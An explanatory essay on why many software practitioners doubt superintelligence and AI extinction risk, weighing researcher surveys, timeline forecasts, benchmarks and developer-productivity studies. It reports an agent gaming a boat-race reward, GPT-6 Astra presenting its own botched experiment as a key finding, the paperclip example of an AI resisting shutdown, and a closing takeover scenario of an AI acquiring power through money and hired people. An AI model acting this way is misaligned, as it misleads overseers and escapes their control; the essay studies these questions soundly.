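# Why many technical people reject superintelligence and extinction risk, and how they read the decisions of AI safety organisations

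## The groups, the terms and the size of the disagreement

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. No such system exists yet. Many professional software developers doubt that one is near, or that it could end humanity. Many AI safety researchers think both are realistic possibilities within years. The two groups also disagree about whether the people giving the warnings mean what they say.

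Both parts of the disagreement surfaced in the same week of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added in the post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a long-standing safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, noted instead that the alarm had returned just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's head of alignment science had put the chance of extinction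 within a decade above 10%, but Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, wrote that such numbers have no data behind them.

### Terms and people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as a machine that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest", and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) adopts this definition. It is a much higher standard than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that roughly matches capable people in all areas. A forecast of AGI is not a forecast of superintelligence, although many writers expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence. They expect this to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs a more capable successor, which designs another, with little human help.

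Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. This includes futures where people survive but never regain any say over what happens to them. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Brookings retells a small failure of alignment in a computer boat race. Developers trained an agent to collect as many game points as possible, expecting it to win the race. Instead, the agent learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished. Safety researchers worry about the same gap between the specified goal and the intended one in a far more capable system.

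Software practitioners build, run or secure software for a living, and many use AI tools every day. AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, and work in companies, non-profits, universities and government. A safety organisation is one that says preventing such a catastrophe is a main purpose. These include non-profits, state institutes and, by its own account, Anthropic, which also sells some of the most capable AI models.

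Much safety research is engineering, and plenty of engineers are worried about AI, so the disagreement doesn't divide engineers from safety researchers. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (those that make the most capable models) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development if that proves necessary. The statement does not mention extinction, and because people chose whether to sign it, the number of signatures doesn't show what share of frontier staff agree. It does show that some people inside these companies are alarmed. By contrast, Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern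 machine learning, puts the risk of extinction close to zero. "Sceptics" therefore means people who give AI extinction this century a very low probability, and "the concerned" means people who give it a substantial one, whatever their jobs.

### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about "AI doom" usually bundle four claims:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. It is near.
3. It would be hard to control.
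4. It could kill everyone.

A person may reject any one of these claims and accept the rest. Few technical people reject the first outright. The philosopher Shannon Vallor comes close. According to Brookings, she argues that general intelligence requires sentience and that nothing inside a language model could support experience, but this rules out only one kind of machine. LeCun doubts the second claim. He too has argued that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, but he expects general intelligence eventually, after "years, maybe decades".

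The Brookings essay accepts that building superintelligence before solving alignment would be extremely risky, but calls the prospect remote. It based that judgment on the state of AI in July 2025, when its author saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do research at the level of a human technician. A year later, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Someone who argues today that superintelligence is remote needs more recent evidence than the essay had.

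The third claim fails if very capable AI remains a tool that does what people tell it. Brookings describes AI models as tools with no purposes of their own, but is not much reassured by this, because a tool can carry out a badly specified order very well. On the fourth claim, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* about speculation on extinction with no specified mechanism. Someone can believe that people might lose control of an AI system and still want an explanation of how that would kill everyone.

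Small differences on each claim multiply. Suppose two people each assign probabilities to four claims, assuming each time that the claims above it are true. The figures are invented.

| Claim | A concerned person | A sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible | 95% | 80% |
| It arrives this century | 80% | 10% |
| People fail to control it | 60% | 20% |
| The failure kills everyone | 40% | 5% |
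| All four together | about 18% | 0.08% |

The two differ by no more than a factor of eight on any single claim, but their final numbers differ by a factor of more than two hundred. This is why two well-informed people can compare final numbers and learn almost nothing about where they disagree. The calculation leaves out disasters that bad actors might cause with weaker AI, so it is not a full estimate of the risk.

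### Where the idea and the organisations came from

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023.

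Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the problem of controlling superintelligent AI to a wide readership. In its best-known example, a superintelligent system is given the goal of making paper clips and takes resources from everything else to make more. The system can foresee that being stopped would mean fewer paper clips, so it protects itself when people try to stop it, and it is much more capable than they are. A badly chosen goal and great ability are enough for this to happen, without malice or consciousness.

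Organisations formed around the argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley dates from 2000, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford opened in 2005. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments. Two months later hundreds of prominent people signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Britain also set up a state institute for AI safety that year.

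People from this community also ran many of the opinion surveys, which is one reason sceptics distrust the results.

### What researchers say about extinction

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed published machine-learning researchers since 2016. Its newest round, from 2024, had 1,580 respondents. The title of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up their answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 respondents, and AI Impacts has documented its methods in unusual detail.

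For that round the team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues, and 15% took part. It gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. The broadest version was about the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A narrower version counted only cases where humans fail to control AI, and another covered only the next 100 years. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

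For the broadest form of the question, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that, depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The typical author in this sample neither dismisses such outcomes nor considers them certain.

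Activists are very unlikely to have dominated the AI Impacts sample, although we don't know what the 85% who did not respond think. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid respondents, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had the same 5% median as everyone else, and that group excludes most of the people who might have taken part because they were worried about AI.

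The estimates are less reliable than the sample. The narrower question, about failures of control, had the higher median, 10%, although a narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the broader one that includes it. A 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues revealed a more serious problem. They first showed people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of extinction fell by a factor of nearly a million. Grace answers that nobody who means 0.0001% would write 5% when 0% and 1% are available, and that the effect has been found only once. The first point is fair, but if a change of format can move an answer that far, many respondents probably have no settled figure in mind, and "5%" is better read as "I would not rule it out" than as a measurement.

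Grace also concedes that, because the question combines extinction with disempowerment, nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Comments from respondents suggest the share may be low. Reporting the result as "a 5% chance that AI kills everyone" therefore overstates what respondents said.

The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential threats are not the main worry for most of them. AI Impacts estimates that only 4% of those invited responded, but the wording of the question matters more than the response rate. A researcher can think extinction 5% likely and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because misinformation is already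 here. Sceptics tend to quote this survey, which measured what is on researchers' minds, while people concerned about extinction tend to quote the other, which measured what researchers will concede when asked about it.

Self-selected groups give far higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of around 50% among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before the discussion began. Estimates from well-known individuals cover almost the whole scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun at under 0.01%, the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at over 95%. It notes that they do not all mean the same thing by "doom".

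### What they say about dates

Forecasts of timing are no more consistent. In an early poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. The equivalent date for every occupation becoming fully automatable, which is nearly the same milestone, was 2116, 69 years later.

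The newest careful figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between April 20 and May 11 of that year, the institute polled AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People can easily omit that assumption when they quote the 2050 date, but including it lowers the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 to about 40% (80% times an even chance).

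Panellists were also predicting one another's judgements, because the institute counts AGI as achieved when most of the panel agrees that it exists. In an earlier round, the institute similarly asked what share of the panel would say that events matched a "rapid progress" scenario. It reported the average answer, 23%, as the scenario's probability, then corrected the text after readers objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

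The panel's dates may be too late. The experts also forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, on a benchmark run by the evaluation group METR. The figure was 1.5 hours when the poll opened, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the poll was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. But AI does best at software, and the institute's definition of AGI also requires AI to outperform lawyers, accountants and managers.

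None of these forecasts shows that an intelligence explosion will follow. The best evidence on that question is an old survey, conducted in 2016 and reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In it, 29% of respondents thought the argument for an explosion was likely to be broadly correct, 50% thought it was unlikely to be, and the rest thought the chances were about even.

Surveys of policy preferences show more unease than the median extinction estimates might suggest. In a survey that Sandle covered in November (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026), more than half the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In a poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast. However, a person can want a slower pace because of jobs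 without thinking about extinction at all.

None of these surveys singles out working software developers. A machine-learning researcher and someone who maintains a bank's payment system may both write code all day, but their experience of AI differs. The common claim that developers are sceptical therefore rests on essays, forum threads and a few prominent voices, which are weaker evidence because they over-represent people with strong opinions and time to write. We can learn the sceptics' reasons from these sources, but not how many developers share them.

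## What software work leads practitioners to expect of AI

Software practitioners spend much of their working time on things that have gone wrong, such as a payment that went through twice or an update that broke older phones. They learn to judge a system by how it performs at its worst. In 2021 a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten wrote that people who used AI in their everyday work worried that "this thing obviously barely works at all" and that somebody would rely on it for something critical, but weren't afraid it would replace humanity.

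AI has improved greatly since then, and few developers would put it that way today. But much of the reasoning behind the remark still holds, and it helps explain why someone who uses AI all day might doubt that superintelligence is near.

### Demonstrations and dependable systems

A demonstration shows that a system can do a task, but not how often it fails. Suppose an AI agent succeeds one time in five. A team that records ten attempts has an 89% chance of capturing at least one success, and the audience sees only that one. The recording is genuine, but an engineer who uses the agent at work also gets the failures.

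Engineers also expect the last few per cent of reliability to take the most work. Early fixes deal with common situations, each of which was causing many failures. The remaining failures come from many rare situations, and a fix for one does little for the others. For example, an online service that works 99% of the time is down for more than three and a half days a year. At 99.99% it is down for less than an hour, but getting there usually takes duplicate machines, constant monitoring and staff on call at night. So when a model's score on a test rises from 90% to 95%, a practitioner doesn't assume that it will soon reach 100%.

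The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave models office projects that would last several weeks, built from thousands of files such as Slack threads and meeting transcripts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met more of the grading criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. A client would have had to check its work on the other 97% before using it, though that work was not necessarily useless, since plenty of competent human work would also miss something on a long checklist. Anthropic has since released stronger versions of the model.

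### Small errors over a long task

Long tasks make the problem worse. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and one wrong step ruins the result, its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that rarely fails at any single step can therefore still fail at most long jobs. A plan to take over the world would presumably need far more than a hundred steps, and people would be trying to stop it.

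By the same arithmetic, AI could improve faster than its users expect. If developers cut the error rate to a tenth, the agent can do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success, from about 69 to about 138. Someone who uses the agent only for short tasks might barely notice the change. METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling within months.

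Google researchers recently measured the gap between what AI models can do occasionally and what they do consistently. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. When one success in four tries at each question was enough, they solved every group. When they had to be right on every try at all four variants, they solved 85.8% of the groups on average. Kelly and colleagues call the best a model can do its ceiling and what it does consistently its floor, and they argue that ordinary benchmarks measure only the ceiling. The least consistent of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between its ceiling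 and its floor.

These results support practitioners who say that a model can score highly and still behave unreliably. They also suggest that multiplying the success rates of individual answers gives too pessimistic an estimate. Passing four tries at each of four variants requires 16 correct answers. A model with an independent 97% chance on each answer would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time, and the best models did much better than that. Their errors must be concentrated in particular questions. On work that avoids those weaknesses, an agent can go much further than the table implies.

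The exam is also a poor measure of how often models fail in ordinary use, because the team deliberately built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and these matter less for maintaining a database than for operating a kitchen robot.

Engineers have long made dependable systems out of undependable parts by checking and retrying. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong, a check catches nine out of ten of those errors, and the agent repeats any step that fails the check. Uncaught errors fall to about 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%. For code, a compiler or an automatic test can often provide such a check, but no automatic test can show whether the finished product is what the customer wanted. Without a reliable check, generating several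 answers is not much more useful than generating one.

### The work around the code

Many developers would add that writing code was never the hardest part of the job. Someone has to find out what customers need, often before the customers themselves know. Someone also has to keep the program running for years while laws, phones and other programs change, and a person has to answer for it if it loses people's money. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer spends 30% of the week writing code. If AI did that part instantly and the other 70% took as long as before, the whole job would go only about 1.4 times as fast.

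AI can also add to the other 70%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but the time colleagues spent reviewing changes, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output. The data are observational, so other changes in the same teams may explain part of these increases. Still, practitioners would predict this pattern if AI made code easier to produce but not easier to check.

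Older developers have also heard earlier promises that new tools would reduce the need for programmers, and the profession kept growing. The designers of COBOL, a programming language from 1959, used English-like commands partly so that managers could read programs. In the early 1980s James Martin published the book *Application Development Without Programmers*. In 1986 the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued in his essay *No Silver Bullet* that no single invention would make programming ten times more productive within a decade, because the hard part is working out exactly what the software should do.

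This history justifies a low prior (the probability given to a claim before seeing new evidence). But the earlier tools needed exact instructions, and anyone who could write those was in effect a programmer. Current models can start from a vague request, prompt the user for details and propose a design, so they do some of the work that Brooks considered hard. Testing them is a better way to find out how much they can do than comparing them with earlier tools such as COBOL.

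The research group Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best models met 65% of those standards on average. It calls this "still a failed task" because a person would have to find and fix the rest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for instance, ran a pilot experiment in which it limited the length of its test models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models, which would worry a manager more than if an employee had left the experiment unfinished.

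*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the November round had the same main result, with none of six models meeting the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two were almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A company choosing between them on benchmarks alone would have missed a large difference in how well they did its work.

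That is good evidence for the practitioner's view, but before publishing the October results, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch had begun to automate that work. If an organisation drops tasks once AI can do them, AI will keep failing the tasks that remain. The number of tasks removed and the rise in the average score are more informative, and by both measures AI is improving.

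### What happened when METR timed developers

In early 2025 METR ran the best-known test of whether AI speeds up experienced developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports on 16 developers working on open-source projects they knew well. They chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most small enough to finish in an hour or two, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

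A developer who knows a large, old project in detail has less to gain from AI than someone starting on unfamiliar code. One of the participants, Domenic Denicola, for example, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

The finding that participants misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points is now more useful than the finding that it slowed them down. If people can't tell whether a tool is making them faster, their impressions of it are weak evidence in either direction. This applies both to enthusiasts who report a tenfold gain and to sceptics whose main argument is "I use it every day and it isn't that good."

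METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, but both margins of error include no effect. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

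METR thinks the real speed-up was larger than its estimates, because the missing people and tasks were probably those where AI helps most. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) objected to posts announcing that METR had found an 18% productivity boost, and he was right that the data cannot support that claim. But the 2025 slowdown is no better a description of AI in late 2026. A participant in the first trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that a slowdown was plausible for the earlier months but "much much harder to believe now". The participant added that citing the result three months later would be a mistake, but people were still citing it more than a year later.

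### Use, trust and changed minds

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that developers are using AI tools more but trusting them less. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the largest survey of developers' attitudes, which received 49,009 responses from 166 countries between May 29 and June 23, 2025, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Of the respondents, 84% were using AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, and 47% used them daily. Only 33% trusted the accuracy of the output, down from 43%, as The Decoder reported, and the share with a favourable view of the tools fell from over 70% to 60%.

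Those two trends are compatible, because people can get a lot of value from a tool whose output they always check, and heavier use gives them more chances to see it fail. The survey therefore supports the claim that working developers found AI unreliable in mid-2025. It included no questions about superintelligence, and the tools its respondents described are now several generations old.

Developers' accounts suggest that the tools became much more useful over the following months. Early in 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, how AI had changed the value of their work. The median answer was that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and respondents expected 2.5 a year later. The exact figures deserve little weight, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff,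 who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group. But the same respondents reported a large change over one year.

Some people who test AI closely now go much further. In September 2026 the engineers' newsletter Latent Space placed GPT-6 Astra in a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers", after its writers tried the model on every practical task they could think of. OpenAI had given them early access, which may have made them more generous. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI at work, is more restrained. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI but still finds important areas where it falls well behind people. He says its weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which were the main complaints of a few years ago. Other careful observers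 remain unconvinced that AI can do the whole job, as Bowley's caution and Epoch's failed tasks show.

The most important reply to the practitioner's case came from an AI researcher in the 2021 comment thread, who said that people in the field knew how poorly current techniques worked and were worried about future systems. Practitioners' experience is with current tools, but the dispute about superintelligence is mainly about how fast AI will change. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, found current AI inadequate for his job but thought it could improve quickly. When he tried to automate his work in February 2026, AI failed every task he gave it. For one task, writing a publishable article from data he supplied, he put the chance of success at 5% by the end of the year and 50% by late 2028 or early 2029.

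Arguments from experience also go out of date quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. On November 8, a reader commenting on Epoch's test still cited 2.5% as the best result.

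AI progress may not continue at its recent speed, and practitioners have good reasons to expect the last part to be slow. Their experience gives them less reason to expect that AI will be easy to control. An agent that makes a serious mistake once in a hundred steps is unlikely to carry out a long secret plan, but it can still do damage if people give it access to bank accounts or power stations. A developer who refuses to let an AI agent change a live system without review is taking a precaution that many safety researchers also recommend, even if the developer thinks talk of extinction is absurd.

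## Arguments against a runaway superintelligence

Sceptics argue from their experience with today's tools, and also from how machines learn, how research advances, how people gain power and how technology spreads. Few use all of these arguments, and some who think language models will never become superintelligent still worry about the AI systems that come after them.

### Whether present methods are enough

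Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, answered the Anthropic employees' warnings of September 2026 within a day. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible. If it is possible, he argued, "we are many, many key technical innovations away", and enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. He had made a similar complaint in late 2025, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, where he imagined somebody giving a bioethics conference an hour-long talk on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would first ask why the speaker expected anyone to clone one. Newport thinks safety researchers skip the equivalent question of why they expect anyone to build a superintelligence.

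Neither essay names the missing innovations, but LeCun has argued for years that one of them is a "world model". In his view, an intelligent system needs this to predict what would happen if it took a particular action, so that it can plan. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. LeCun thinks this teaches it a great deal about language and too little about the physical world. In talks he compares a language model with a four-year-old child, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The child's eyes send the brain roughly two megabytes a second, or about 10¹⁴ bytes over that time. A large model's training text contains about as much data, and would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

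Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks pick up statistical patterns and become unreliable when a case differs from their training examples. For example, a network that has only seen short multiplication problems may fail on longer ones, while an ordinary program can multiply numbers of any length because it follows a rule. Marcus wants systems that combine networks with explicit rules. He is still concerned about AI, and he signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

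The best reply came from a safety researcher who also doubts that language models will become superintelligent. In a comment under Newport's earlier essay, the researcher wrote that human brains work by algorithms nobody has found yet. Once they are found, fast chips could run many copies, which would amount to superintelligence even if no AI ever redesigned itself. Twenty years is enough time for several new approaches to AI to appear and mature, and the researcher thought even odds of superintelligence within that period were reasonable. The comment named LeCun, François Chollet and Richard Sutton as experts who doubt language models but still consider this plausible. LeCun is working on a new approach himself, having left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models. Planning safeguards makes sense when thousands of experts are spending billions to build something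 dangerous.

Another reader answered that experts have a poor record of predicting such dates, and that fusion power is always said to be fifteen years away. That is a good reason to distrust a precise forecast, but it doesn't justify confidence that superintelligence is more than twenty years off.

Language models have also passed limits that sceptics set for them. Marcus's article appeared less than nine months before ChatGPT. In late 2025 Newport wrote that the best coding models struggled to consistently produce anything beyond basic demonstrations. That no longer fits the developers' accounts or the freelance-project scores of 2026. A reader of Newport's newer essay pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, on which the best models went from 2% early in 2026 to a complete solution by September. Someone else replied that such tests don't measure raw intelligence.

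Marcus can fairly say that the systems changed too. Today's agents write and run ordinary programs when they need exact arithmetic, which is close to the combination he asked for. But this supports his opponents at least as much, because developers added a missing piece within a few years. The sceptics may well be right that something important is still missing, but they have not shown that it will take long to find.

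### Whether self-improvement would run away

Newport calls recursive self-improvement a "trope" that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with the technical details. The main question is whether AI gets better at improving itself faster than the remaining problems get harder.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the first new generation of AI takes 12 months to build and each generation does research twice as fast as the one before. If every advance needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second generation takes 9 months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2). But if the work more than doubles each time, each generation takes longer to build than the last.

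| Work for each advance, compared with the last | Second generation | Fifth generation | First five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 4 months | 3 years |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 5 years |
| 3 times | 18 months | 5 years | 13 years |

If the work grows by half with each step, the steps become so short that any number of them would fit into four years, at least until progress reached a physical limit such as the supply of chips. If the work triples with each step, progress slows down even though AI keeps improving itself.

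Chollet, then a Google engineer and known for the machine-learning library Keras, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that self-improving AI would not run away, because the work needed for each further improvement grows too fast. His example was science, which already improves itself because scientists use its results to do more science. The number of researchers and their funding grew enormously during the twentieth century, yet by his reckoning physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. As a field grows, its easier discoveries run out, and researchers spend more of their time learning what others know and coordinating with them.

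Chollet also rejected the idea of a single mind redesigning itself. He argued that intelligence works only with a particular body, upbringing and set of tools. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, would probably not survive for long. In his view, most of what lets people solve hard problems is outside their heads, in language, books and institutions. No individual human has ever designed something more intelligent than a human, so he saw no reason to expect that a single AI somewhat cleverer than a person could.

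Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, made related points in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He argued that a brain surgeon can't find the part of the brain that is good at brain surgery, operate on it and repeat the process. He also argued that children need years of contact with the world and other people to become capable adults, and that an artificial mind might need something similar. Katja Grace of AI Impacts also thinks the leap from a feedback loop to an intelligence explosion needs more support. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she notes that technology has long helped people improve technology, and that anyone confident of disaster needs evidence that this particular loop is fast.

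Yudkowsky replied to Chollet soon after the essay appeared. One weakness in the comparison with physics is that scientists' brains did not improve between 1900 and 2000. The history of physics is therefore evidence about the effect of adding researchers of the same ability, but weak evidence about researchers who become more able with each generation. An AI also would not have to start alone on the ocean floor. A language model learns from much of what civilisation has written down, and a company can run thousands of copies that share their results. Ceglowski's surgeon faces a problem that software avoids, because developers can copy an AI, change the copy, test it and discard it if it gets worse.

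The need for experiments is harder to avoid. As with the developer's week, the part that AI can't speed up limits the overall gain. If waiting for experiments takes 20% of the time in AI research, instant thinking and coding would make the research at most five times as fast, unless AI also learned more from each experiment. That would still fit ten years of progress into two, which might be too fast for governments to keep up with, even if it isn't an explosion in the mathematical sense.

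Chollet and Ceglowski show that runaway growth isn't automatic, but their analogies can't determine how fast the work needed for each further improvement grows. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research are much better evidence, and these hardly existed when they wrote.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Even a superintelligent machine might not be able to do much with its intelligence. Ceglowski suggested that Einstein, despite his intelligence, could not have got an unwilling cat into a carrier. Similarly, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to cull emus in 1932, but most of the birds escaped.

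Bryan Cantrill, co-founder of the server company Oxide, made a similar argument from engineering in his 2023 talk *Intelligence Is Not Enough*. He described faults that his team met while building its first server, when the documentation was wrong or missing and the engineers had to keep testing the hardware. Solving them took stubbornness, teamwork and optimism as much as intellect. Many practitioners will recognise this, but an AI agent doesn't need to feel optimistic to keep trying fixes. It would still depend on people for physical tasks, such as plugging in test equipment, until robots can do them.

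Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that power comes largely from "having the authority and trust to get lots of people to collaborate". He points out that physicists don't run the world. Training a model to write better code doesn't obviously give it that authority or trust. Grace adds that human achievements mostly come from societies. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. She also cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

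The most detailed argument of this kind is in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They note that one species can wipe out another by competing with it for resources, hunting or consuming too many of its members, or changing its environment. AI does not yet compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and data centres. A superintelligent AI would presumably understand this and want to keep them alive. It could do without them only if machines ran every mine, shipping route, power station and chip factory. Richards and colleagues call the steps towards such an economy checkpoints, at which people could notice the danger and intervene. Giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint. They consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence very unlikely but not impossible, and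 they don't want research on it to stop.

People who take the risk seriously reply that an AI does not need hands or an army of its own if it can act through people, money and computer networks. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* counts money and control over widely useful technologies as forms of power because both can serve many different goals. An AI with a bank account could rent servers and hire people who never learn who employs them. Patel's example of Stalin also supports this reply, because Stalin relied on other people to carry out his orders. A commenter under the essay added that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could cooperate more closely than any human organisation.

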